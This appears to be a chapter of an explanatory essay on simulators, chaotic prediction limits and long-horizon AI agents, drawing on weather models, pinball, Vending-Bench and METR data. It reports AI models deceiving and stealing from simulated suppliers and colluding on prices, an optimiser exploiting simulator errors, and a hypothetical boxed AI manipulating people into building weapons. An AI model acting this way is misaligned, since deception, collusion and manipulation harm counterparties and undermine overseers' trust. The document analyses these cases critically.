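Realism can interfere with training. Some train-driving simulators showed a zebra pattern in the side windows instead of passing telegraph poles, because the simulated poles flickered at certain speeds and distracted the trainees.

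An AI system trained in a bad simulator is most like the automatic system in this list. Hodges's example is DRIVE, a program that scheduled repairs for the US Air Force. DRIVE assumed that parts fail more predictably than decades of data showed, but this didn't matter as long as the Air Force could measure whether the repair schedule worked. Hodges warns against testing such a system inside its own model, where all its assumptions are true and the test is as easy as possible. By the same reasoning, a policy's score in the simulator where it trained is very weak evidence that the policy will work elsewhere.

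A bad simulator can still help to reject plans. In the combat simulation JANUS, new weapons always worked as advertised. A weapon that did badly in JANUS would probably do worse in a real war, so analysts could reject it, but a good result did not show that a weapon was worth buying. To argue this way, analysts must know which side the simulator's errors favour, and Hodges notes that this becomes harder to establish as a model gets more complicated.

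### When an optimiser trains in the model

Validation covers situations that have already occurred or that somebody thought to test, but an optimiser may reach others. Suppose an AI system trains in model B of the city's reservoir to pump as much water as possible without lowering the level. It will choose to pump 8 million cubic metres a year, a rate the city has never tried. If model A is correct, the level will fall by 60 cm a year, even though model B matched every year on record.

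More generally, let C be the largest factor by which a policy encounters any situation more often than the validation data did. Then

average error under the policy ≤ C × average error in validation.

Suppose a simulator is always wrong in one rare kind of situation, which makes up 1% of the validation cases, and right in the other 99%. If a trained policy spends half its time in that situation, C is 50 and the simulator is wrong half the time. If the policy reaches situations that the validation data never included, C is infinite, and the validation result doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy under that policy.

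This is a worst case, and the simulator may happen to be right in the new situations. But training makes that less likely, because it favours policies that exploit the simulator's errors, as it does in learned world models. Even the ratio of margin to uncertainty would be a risky reward, because an optimiser could raise it by finding a plan whose uncertainty the model underestimates instead of one with a larger margin.

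People who use models for forecasting or design can limit this risk. Climate scientists usually run a few scenarios chosen by people, and the designers of WR-1 started from tested weapons. An AI system could also stay close to what people have already tried, as Dreamer 4 stayed close to human play. However, the main reason to search for strategies in a simulator is to find ones that nobody has tried, and validation provides the least support for those.

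Researchers can partly make up for this by validating again after training, focusing on whatever the new strategy depends on. If a simulated war plan works only because the enemy surrenders after losing its ports, historians can look for cases where countries lost their ports and see what they did. That is much easier than validating a whole model of war. If the assumption is wrong, the modellers can correct it and retrain the system, but they will have to check the next plan too, because it may depend on a different error.

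## Chaos and the limits of prediction

Even a simulator with the right equations can make wrong predictions. In a *chaotic* system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until they change the outcome completely, and nobody can measure the starting state perfectly. This limits how far ahead anyone can forecast such a system in detail. Some researchers argue that it also limits what any planner could achieve, however intelligent, but that conclusion is much harder to support.

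### How errors grow

While an error is small, a chaotic system multiplies it, on average, by the same factor in every unit of time. An initial error δ₀ therefore grows as

δ(t) = δ₀ · e^(λt),

where λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*. The error doubles every (ln 2)/λ units of time. A system is chaotic if λ is positive and its motion stays within limits, as the weather does. (Compound interest also grows exponentially, but a savings account isn't chaotic, because the balance just keeps rising.)

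Suppose that a forecast stops being useful when its error reaches a tolerance Δ. Setting δ(t) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the *predictability horizon*:

t = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ₀).

If Δ is the typical difference between two randomly chosen states, a forecast beyond the horizon is no better than the long-run averages. The horizon depends on the logarithm of the initial error δ₀, so measuring the initial state ten times more precisely extends it by about 3.3 doubling times, and measuring it a million times more precisely extends it by only six times as much.

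Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. A ball bounces without friction between three round discs, each with a radius R of 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from the others. Imagine two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance db apart. They hit the curved disc at slightly different points, where the angle of the surface differs by dθ = db/(R cos θ). Each ball bounces off at the angle at which it arrived, so their new paths differ by 2dθ. By the time they reach the next disc, the gap between them is at least

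2L · dθ = (2L/R) · db/cos θ ≥ (2L/R) · db = 5db.

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce, which makes λ at least ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. At exactly fivefold growth, the horizon formula gives:

| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 0.1 nanometres (about the width of an atom) | 11.9 |

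An initial error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than a disc's radius, so a ball predicted to hit the centre of a disc could miss it. Measuring ten times more precisely extends the prediction by only about 1.4 bounces.

Heninger treats an atom's width as the best precision possible, partly because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. But the principle allows much finer precision for something as heavy as a pinball. A rough calculation for an 80-gram ball gives a quantum limit of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, about ten million times smaller than an atom's width. Even that precision would only extend the forecast from about 12 bounces to about 22, and the constant jostling of atoms in the ball and the discs would probably spoil it sooner.

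### Lorenz's fixed horizon

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that the atmosphere has a stricter limit than the formula, which suggests that better instruments can always extend a forecast a little. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), he argued that two almost identical states of such a flow become as different as two random ones within a fixed time, and that reducing the initial difference does not lengthen that time. With numbers chosen to resemble the Earth's atmosphere, his model gave a horizon of about an hour for motions the size of a cumulus cloud, a few days for large weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

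The reason is that small motions change faster than large ones. An error in a gust spoils the forecast of the gust within seconds, then spreads to the surrounding cloud, then to the storm. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, describe a simple calculation by Douglas Lilly. An error takes about one turnover time, the time a whirl needs to go round once, to spread to whirls twice as large. In turbulence, halving the size of a whirl cuts its turnover time to about 63%. If T₀ is the turnover time of the largest whirls, an error that starts at an infinitely small scale reaches them after

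T₀(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = T₀/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7T₀.

Infinitely many steps take a finite time because each earlier step is so much quicker. Suppose the largest whirls are 1,000 km across and take five days to turn over:

| Size of the whirls where the error starts | Time until it spoils the forecast of the largest |
|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 5.0 days |
| 125 km | 11.4 days |
| 1 km | 13.4 days |
| 1 metre | 13.5 days |

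Improving the resolution of the measurements from 1 km to 1 metre extends the forecast by about two hours. Removing every error in whirls larger than a molecule would add about another minute. In ordinary chaos, by contrast, each thousandfold improvement would extend the forecast by the same amount, the time errors take to double ten times.

A single formula covers both cases if the growth rate λ can depend on the size of the error:

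T = ∫ dδ / (λ(δ) · δ), from δ₀ to Δ.

If λ is constant, the integral gives the earlier logarithm. In turbulence, λ is roughly ε/δ², where ε is the rate at which energy enters the flow, and the integral is (Δ² − δ₀²)/2ε, which is finite even when δ₀ is zero. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) makes the more general point that the horizon is strictly finite if the growth rate of errors rises fast enough as the errors get smaller.

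In real air, viscosity smooths out whirls smaller than about a millimetre. Below that size, errors grow exponentially again, so better measurement would again extend the prediction horizon, but not by a useful amount. With the figures that Valadão and colleagues give for ordinary wind, extending it by one turnover of the largest whirls would mean shrinking the initial error by a factor of 1 followed by about 13,700 zeros. The random motion of air molecules would make such precision pointless. It may also prevent a disturbance as small as a butterfly's wingbeat from affecting the weather. In the researchers' simplified model of turbulence, viscosity first shrinks a very small disturbance, sometimes until it is indistinguishable from molecular noise.

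Whether the atmosphere has a strict limit of this kind is still uncertain. *The real butterfly effect*, a 2014 paper by Tim Palmer and colleagues, finds support for it in weather models and past forecasts. But nobody has proved that the equations of fluid motion imply such a limit, and Palmer and colleagues think that the effect comes and goes. Forecasters can often predict when it will occur by running an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) examined measurements of a real turbulent flow and found the kinds of error growth Lorenz expected. By contrast, *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) used equations for two-dimensional flow and found that interactions among many scales could make the largest motions easier to predict.

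Even if the limit exists, today's forecasts may fail for other reasons. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied simulations of two winter storms and concluded that errors in large-scale patterns may often be the main problem. That would help forecasters, because they can measure large patterns much better than gusts.

### A month of skill, with hindsight

AI weather models have reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be predicted. Two of the best known, GraphCast from Google DeepMind and Pangu-Weather from Huawei, are world models trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather.

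Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested how far ahead GraphCast could forecast from the best possible starting conditions. They ran a forecast from ERA5's estimate of the atmosphere, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated how to adjust the starting conditions to reduce the error. They repeated this process many times for each of 732 starting times in 2020. Ten days into the forecasts, the squared error was on average 86% lower than in ordinary GraphCast forecasts, and the smallest improvement was 77%. In 61 forecasts whose starting conditions were adjusted to fit 32 days of weather, useful skill lasted 27.5 days and detectable skill lasted 33.

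No forecaster could have done this at the time, because the method uses the weather it is supposed to predict. The starting conditions also seem to have suited GraphCast particularly well. When the researchers gave them to Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21% on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Pangu-Weather cannot use all the information in GraphCast's starting conditions. Still, much of the adjustment probably corrected for GraphCast's own faults rather than errors in ERA5.

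Vonich and Hakim consider whether they had found an *adversarial example*, a subtle change to the input that exploits a quirk of a neural network. They point out that the average adjustment makes physical sense, because it strengthens the circulation of air between the tropics and subtropics, which ERA5 appears to underestimate, judging by weather balloon measurements. But applying it to every forecast reduced the error by only 1–2%. Nearly all the benefit came from adjustments specific to each date, and the physical pattern in the average is little help in judging whether those are adversarial.

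They suspect that small-scale errors affect large-scale weather less than Lorenz thought, and that the real atmosphere is predictable for at least a month. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears from the headline figure. GraphCast is chaotic, so small changes to the starting conditions can greatly change its forecast. An optimiser given the weather that actually occurred can use this sensitivity to find starting conditions that produce a matching forecast. Finding such conditions for a month of real weather does not show that better observations would have identified them in advance.

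### Forecasting well without the butterfly effect

In a physics-based weather model, the smallest disturbances grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In AI weather models, small disturbances grow no faster than large ones. These models still have ordinary chaos but lack the effect Lorenz described in 1969. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace this to the training data and argue that the same cause helps explain why the models forecast so well.

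The data describe the atmosphere only at widely spaced points and often at intervals of several hours, so they leave out the small, fast motions through which errors spread. A network can learn the average effect of those motions on large weather systems without having to represent the motions themselves. The atmosphere it learns to simulate is therefore calmer than the real one, and errors grow more slowly in it.

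Pangu-Weather allows a partial test because it consists of four separate networks, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. When each network was run by itself, the 24-hour one gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but showed no butterfly effect. The 1-hour one showed something quite like a butterfly effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

This test doesn't isolate the cause. The 1-hour network takes 24 times as many steps, so its errors have more chances to compound, as in any learned world model. It also produced more small-scale variation than is physically plausible. Better evidence comes from Lorenz 96, a much simpler system in which eight slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. The researchers trained 12 networks of the same design on different selections of the data. Networks trained only on the slow variables failed to reproduce the butterfly effect, even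 with the shortest time step. The network trained on every variable at every step came close to reproducing it, but its forecasts of the slow variables had about seven times the error of forecasts from the network trained on the coarsest data.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to run the weather backwards. A network trained on ERA5 could reconstruct earlier weather with useful skill for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for its forward-running counterpart. Such a reconstruction should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase differences as time goes forward, so reversing them magnifies every small error. In Lorenz 96, the network with complete data failed to run backwards, as one would expect from a real physical system.

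A learned simulator that forecasts accurately may still respond unrealistically to small changes, which is a risk when training an agent in it. The AI weather models are excellent at forecasting storms days ahead, but an agent trained in one could wrongly learn that small actions have orderly effects for weeks, because the model leaves out the disturbances that would disrupt those effects. The robot world models in *WorldFailBench* similarly underestimated how much small changes to a scene affected a policy.

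Vonich and Hakim used an optimiser to search for the input that gave the best result in one simulator, much as a planner would. In another simulator trained on the same kind of data, about two-thirds of the improvement had disappeared by day four. This suggests that people should be suspicious of a plan that depends on a long chain of exact consequences, even if it came from a simulator with an outstanding forecasting record.

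Adding the missing detail made the forecasts worse, so it may not solve the problem. Hassanzadeh and colleagues consider coarse data an advantage for predicting large weather systems a few days ahead, but a defect for studying how errors grow or simulating the climate over long periods.

### From chaos to a ceiling on planning

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies these limits to advanced AI. It describes a story in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, which starts a chain of events that ends with factories building weapons for the AI. No amount of intelligence would make such a plan reliable, because somewhere along the chain an unpredictable system would intervene. AI Impacts acknowledges that few people's worries about AI depend on this story. A broader version of the argument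 goes like this:

1. To reach a distant goal, a planner has to predict what its actions will lead to.
2. Many of the systems that matter, such as markets and human brains, are chaotic.
3. Nobody can predict a chaotic system in detail beyond a horizon that better measurement barely extends.
4. Beyond that horizon, extra intelligence is of little use, so even a superintelligent AI would plan only slightly better than people do.

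The claim about the prediction horizon is well supported for chaotic systems, but the claims about human affairs and about what planning requires are much weaker.

### Are human affairs chaotic?

Nobody has shown that whole societies or economies are chaotic in the technical sense. Researchers would need to separate the growth of small errors from ordinary noise, which requires long, precise records of a system whose rules stay the same. Economic records are short, and laws and technology change over the period they cover. Economists searched price and output data for chaos in the 1980s and 1990s and found much complicated behaviour but no generally accepted example of chaos.

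AI Impacts is cautious about calling most of the candidate systems chaotic. Traffic may sometimes be chaotic, since engineers often model it with equations from fluid mechanics. Populations in a complex food web probably can be chaotic, but it is hard to tell whether they are or are just responding to chaotic weather. Markets seem likely to involve some chaos, but AI Impacts thinks it matters more that people look for patterns and trade on them, which makes the patterns disappear.

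The evidence for chaos is strongest for parts of the brain. Single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically in some conditions and regularly in others. Where they are chaotic, errors typically grow severalfold in less than a second. A perfect copy of a minister's brain might therefore stop matching the original almost at once. The minister would still be predictable in some respects, because many decisions depend on stable habits and interests. AI Impacts suggests that rules of thumb about people may work better over long periods than a detailed simulation of their neurons.

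Human affairs can be unpredictable without being chaotic. The teams that tried to forecast children's lives from thousands of survey answers were probably missing information, and an opponent may choose a move because nobody expects it. The weather also makes societies somewhat unpredictable. A storm in the English Channel delayed the D-Day landings by a day in 1944, and nobody could have forecast it a year earlier. Detailed predictions of history are therefore impossible over long periods, even if nobody knows how chaotic society itself is.

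### Planning without a detailed forecast

Heninger argues that a player who doesn't know what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently, but the same article explains how expert pinball players manage to. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores points and sends the ball back, and keep it away from the discs. They cannot predict the twelfth bounce, but they rarely let the ball bounce that many times. Planners can work around the limit on prediction in at least four ways, each suited to different problems.

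**Relying on averages.** Forecasters cannot predict the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but they can easily predict that July will be warmer than January. In *Climatic Predictability*, Lorenz (1975) drew a similar distinction between the daily sequence of weather, which he thought could not be predicted more than a few weeks ahead, and its statistics. Averages can also be predictable for longer when parts of a system change slowly. ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, reports that it can usefully forecast monthly sea temperatures linked to El Niño several months ahead.

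Averages are enough for an insurer setting premiums, a hospital deciding how many beds it needs or a city designing a reservoir. They also suit trial-and-error learning in a simulator. A program can run thousands of rollouts from slightly different starts and choose the policy that does best on average, without having to predict any single rollout. But averages give little help with a single decisive event, such as one battle. They can also change, and data from before a change would be a poor guide to what follows. Lorenz warned that some systems keep one set of averages for a long time and then switch to another, as the Earth may do between ice ages and warmer periods.

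**Correcting along the way.** A planner who can keep observing the system and adjusting it only needs to predict as far as the next adjustment. If τ is the time between adjustments, keeping the error below Δ requires each one to reduce it to

Δ · e^(−λτ).

Suppose a camera tracks the pinball and a magnet nudges it after every bounce. To keep the error under 2 millimetres, the system has to correct the ball's position to within 0.4 millimetres each time. It could control the ball this way for a thousand bounces, whereas a player who only launches the ball would need atomic precision to control it for 12. Engineers use the same kind of repeated correction to control many unstable systems. Aircraft fly through turbulence that no one forecast, and fusion experiments hold extremely hot gas in place by continually adjusting magnetic fields.

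Much ordinary planning relies on correcting errors as they appear. A retailer reorders stock every week, and a health ministry changes its rules as infections rise. The planner has to see the error in time and have the power to correct it. An unguided missile can't change course, and a government can't take back a declaration of war. Correction also works badly when results arrive late, as they do for a ten-year industrial policy.

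Expert pinball players avoid the unpredictable parts of the game, and a farmer can install irrigation instead of trying to forecast rain. City planners try to keep traffic out of the conditions in which its flow becomes erratic. Companies sign long contracts and keep spare parts for similar reasons. These precautions use up money or opportunities, but they reduce how much people need to know about the future.

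Avoiding chaos works best when nobody is trying to cause it. A weaker army may want a confused battle because it would lose an orderly one. Heninger suspects that pinball designers also create chaos deliberately when they release extra balls after a player has used the same ramp several times.

**Steering with small pushes.** The sensitivity that ruins forecasts can also make a system easy to control. Take an equation that biologists use as a simple model of an animal population:

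next x = 4x(1 − x).

Suppose each step replaces a number x with 4x(1 − x). Without control, x wanders chaotically between 0 and 1. If x is exactly 0.75, it stays there, but any small error e roughly doubles in size at each step, becoming −2e − 4e². A controller can hold x at 0.75 by adding 2e at each step, which cancels most of the error. If its largest possible correction is 0.01, it has to wait until x comes within 0.005 of 0.75, which takes about 136 steps on average. After the first correction, the remaining error is at most 0.0001, so the next correction is at most 0.0002.

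The physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke described a general method of this kind in 1990, and experimenters have since used similar methods on lasers and vibrating metal strips. In a related example from spaceflight, NASA redirected an old spacecraft to a comet in the early 1980s, using small amounts of fuel and several carefully timed passes of the Moon.

The controller in the example checks x at every step, so this reply doesn't show that an AI in a box could steer the world with a few well-chosen words, as it may seem to. Using a single push today to cause a particular event in a year takes as much precision as forecasting that event, so it is limited by the same horizon. Steering also requires a good model of how the system responds, which physicists have for spacecraft and nobody has for governments. Other people are also trying to influence events. Small pushes are therefore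 most promising for physical systems that a controller can measure often and that no one else is trying to steer.

### What chaos implies about superintelligence

Together, these methods allow planning without the prediction that the argument assumes it requires. Humans reached the Moon despite the same chaos, so chaos alone doesn't make long projects impossible. It also doesn't imply that people have already found most of what is predictable. Computers turned out to be capable of much better chess than the best humans, and there is no general way to work out in advance how much room for improvement remains in business or war.

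Barak and Edelman suggest that intelligence may matter less in jobs with long-term goals. According to AI Impacts, they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists scored higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that leaders may also need other qualities, such as charisma, and that the people who choose them trade some intelligence for these. It accepts that chaos can reduce the benefit of extra intelligence, but doubts that people with narrow AI tools could keep up with a superintelligent system.

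Chaos may even favour an AI system in some contests, because speed can make up for a lack of precision. In the pinball example, a controller that acts after every bounce has to correct the ball's position to within 0.4 millimetres, while one that acts only after every third bounce has to correct it to within 0.016 millimetres, which is 25 times the precision. An AI system that detected a change in a market or on a battlefield within seconds could do well with a fairly crude model of what comes next, while a slower human opponent would need a much better one. The advantage would be greatest where the system could act and see the results quickly, and smallest for a decision that nobody can revise.

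## From simulated practice to long real-world tasks

A company's first year or a military campaign involves thousands of decisions, and often nobody knows how well it went until the end. A simulator can compress the year into a few minutes, so an agent can repeat it thousands of times. But each run still ends in a single result, and the agent has to work out which decisions caused it.

### One verdict for many decisions

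If an attempt passes with probability p, learning whether it passed provides

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. The maximum is 1 bit, when p is 0.5. In the earlier example of a hundred-step task, where about 0.6% of attempts succeed, an attempt provides about 0.05 bits on average. Adding steps never raises the maximum, although it gives the agent more decisions to learn about. Researchers call the problem of dividing the verdict among the decisions *credit assignment*.

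Suppose the manager of a simulated shop makes 101 decisions a year. Each is equally likely to be good or bad, all of them matter equally, and the year succeeds if at least 51 are good. The agent wants to know whether one choice, such as switching to a new supplier, was good. Years with the good choice succeed 54% of the time, and years with the bad one succeed 46% of the time. The agent needs about 630 simulated years before this 8-point gap is twice its standard error.

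| Decisions per year | Success rate with the good choice | With the bad choice | Simulated years needed | Total decisions simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 54.0% | 46.0% | 630 | 64,000 |
| 1,001 | 51.3% | 48.7% | 6,300 | 6.3 million |
| 10,001 | 50.4% | 49.6% | 63,000 | 630 million |

A task with ten times as many decisions takes about a hundred times as much practice, because the agent needs ten times as many attempts and each attempt is ten times as long.

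Even if the agent could see exactly how many of its 101 decisions were good, it would still need about 400 years to measure the supplier's effect, because most of the noise comes from the other 100 decisions. Replaying the year in a simulator helps much more than a detailed score. The simulator can run the same year twice, with the same luck and the same other decisions, and change only the supplier. With an exact score, one pair of runs is then enough to measure the effect. No real shop can do this, but the comparison is only as accurate as the simulator's prediction of what the other supplier would have done.

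### Getting more out of each attempt

Designers can reward progress along the way, for example by giving the shop manager points for each week's sales. This assumes that sales lead to profit, and an agent can easily raise sales by selling below cost. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), and at each step the agent receives

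γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount on later rewards. An agent that gains points by reaching a promising state loses them again if the promise comes to nothing. The method protects the goal, but a badly chosen Φ can still send the agent in the wrong direction for a long time.

A value function provides intermediate feedback without a designer's guess. If V(s) is the estimated future reward from state s, and r is the reward for the latest step, the agent learns from

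δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Suppose the estimate for the rest of the year rises from $3,000 to $3,400 when the manager signs a contract. Ignoring discounting, the contract earns $400 of credit that day instead of a share of the credit for the year's result in December. This assumes that the estimate is accurate, which usually requires many similar earlier years, and that the agent can observe whatever matters. If the shop's best customer is about to move away, the accounts won't show it.

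Another remedy is to split the task into parts short enough to score separately. Dreamer 4, for example, was given a fixed sequence of steps towards a diamond. This requires knowing the right parts, and the parts have to fit together. If a task has ten parts and each independently succeeds 90% of the time, all ten succeed only about 35% of the time. Parts can also conflict. For example, a purchasing agent rewarded for low costs may buy stock that the sales agent can't sell.

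These remedies work best where people already know what good progress looks like. This limits their use in strategy, where an army that gives up ground may be losing or setting a trap.

### A simulated vending machine and a real one

Small businesses run by AI agents allow an unusually direct comparison between simulation and reality. In 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests such agents, published Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine. A language model wrote the suppliers' emails, and a formula calculated sales from prices, the weather and the day of the week. Claude 3.7 Sonnet started with $500 and ended with about $1,570 on average.

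That spring, Anthropic and Andon Labs had the same model run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop began with about $1,000 and had less than $800 a month later. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost about $15, and let staff talk it into discounts. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), the model could research suppliers and manage stock, but its mistakes and discounts compounded.

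One month in one shop is a small sample, and employees of an AI company are unusually keen to test an AI shopkeeper. Still, the losses came largely from customers arguing about the price, which the simulated customers could not do. The second phase went better, but it introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and extra agents at the same time, so nobody can tell which change helped.

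Andon Labs then expanded the real trials. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, where agents decided what to stock and people did the physical work. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), one machine went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated its agent into giving away all its stock.

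According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version of the simulation draws on real deployments and adds complications such as dishonest suppliers. The agent still starts with $500, and its score is its bank balance after a simulated year. GPT-6 Astra leads the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with an average balance of $15,515. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times as much.

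Real businesses run by agents have not kept pace with these scores. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, an agent that manages a shop in San Francisco, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Many managers would have done the same, but Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. According to Slashdot, the shop had no customers when SFGate visited in September 2026 and was losing money fast. Another agent runs a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described a promising first two weeks, but the café had made a loss by the end of its second month.

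A shop with rent and staff is much harder to run than a vending machine, and many new shops with human managers also lose money. Without a similar shop run by a person, there is no way to tell from these cases how much worse the agents are than human managers. But the cases do show that a large balance in a simulation is a poor guide to whether a model can run a profitable business. They provide less evidence about training, because Vending-Bench is a test and there is no public sign that these models practised on it.

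Some of the simulated profit may also depend on how the suppliers behave. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reported that all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A real supplier might sue or refuse to deliver again. Whether cheating is profitable in the simulation depends on how its designers made suppliers respond, so a model that trained there could learn that theft increases profit.

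Competition between agents raises the same difficulty. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. That tactic could work against other language models but backfire against a nearby shopkeeper who remembers it for years.

Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson wants to improve the tests by turning the operating records of real cafés, shops and radio stations into repeatable evaluations (Petersson 2026, *Vending-Bench*). This should make the situations more realistic. But a record contains only what followed the choices the agent made, so a simulator still has to supply the consequences of any other choice.

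### Time horizons and work that is hard to score

Software and AI research also allow a comparison between tasks built for testing and ordinary work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's *time horizon* as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the model try them, and fits a curve of its success rate against the human times. Because the horizon is measured in human time, a model with a one-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a person an hour.

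In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 27-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

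Tenfold increases in task length, measured by how long people take, also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR also tested models on work that no program can score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating is hard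 to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can be competent without being worth running. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

OpenAI's records of its own research fill in part of the picture. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of assignments that agents completed without human help:

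| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents therefore failed slightly more than half the time on real assignments of 2 to 4 hours, while on METR's measure the best public models succeeded half the time on 27-hour tasks. OpenAI presumably counted an agent that needed one hint as a failure, but differences in definition probably don't explain the whole gap. Real assignments depend on knowledge that colleagues have never written down, and nobody has prepared a tidy environment for them.

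Naam (2026) estimates an even larger gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. These ratios are less certain than the success rates because they rely on extrapolation. OpenAI's success rate on the longer assignments nearly tripled in seven months, so the gap doesn't mean that real-world progress is slow.

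Difficulty in checking the work can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of assignments to write code for running finished models, even though programs can test that code fairly well. Judgement still matters for choosing the work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still decided which ideas and results to pursue.

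AI models have had similar success in cybersecurity simulations. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, but nobody was actively defending that network.

### New data or better judgement

If skill carries over only partly, a system needs some feedback from the real world, and researchers disagree about how much. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, treats new data as the bottleneck. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he starts by asking why humans became so capable so quickly. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, and before culture existed, nearly everything it learned was lost when the individual died. If culture passes on even one ten-thousandth of that learning, knowledge accumulates about 100,000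 times as fast as through evolution.

Pope argues that AI has no comparable untapped resource, because developers already put most of their computing power into training one model and keep the result. Humans became competent at so many things by steadily widening what each generation could learn from, partly through science. On this view, an AI system won't suddenly become good at everything unless its training data become correspondingly broad. Pope still thinks progress could become very fast if AI systems did AI research or actively collected useful data.

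Byrnes objects in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that this leaves out most of how people make progress. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without new data or a proof checker. They can do this because they have *discernment*, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else they know. Byrnes compares outside evidence to fuel, and discernment to the engine and steering wheel. A scientist needs discernment to decide which measurement to make and what the result means, and some scientists have made far more lasting progress per measurement than others. Discernment can improve with practice, even when nobody supplies the right answers.

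Byrnes and Pope are closer than they first appear. Byrnes quotes Pope as saying that a system can teach itself if it is better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones. They differ on whether that ability can keep growing without an outside check. Pu and colleagues' experiments give a reason to doubt that it can. Models that learned from their own agreement became confident and wrong, though these were small models and agreement is a crude form of judgement. METR tested discernment more directly, using philosophical arguments, and models still did worse than people.

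Mathematics is also the most favourable case for Byrnes, because a false idea there tends to produce a contradiction that a careful thinker can find on paper. But a false belief about how a rival government would react to a blockade can be consistent with everything else a general knows. Discernment can make scarce feedback go much further, but it can't replace the evidence needed to choose between consistent beliefs. A good thinker could notice that the two models of the city's reservoir disagreed about higher pumping, but only a trial could show which was right.

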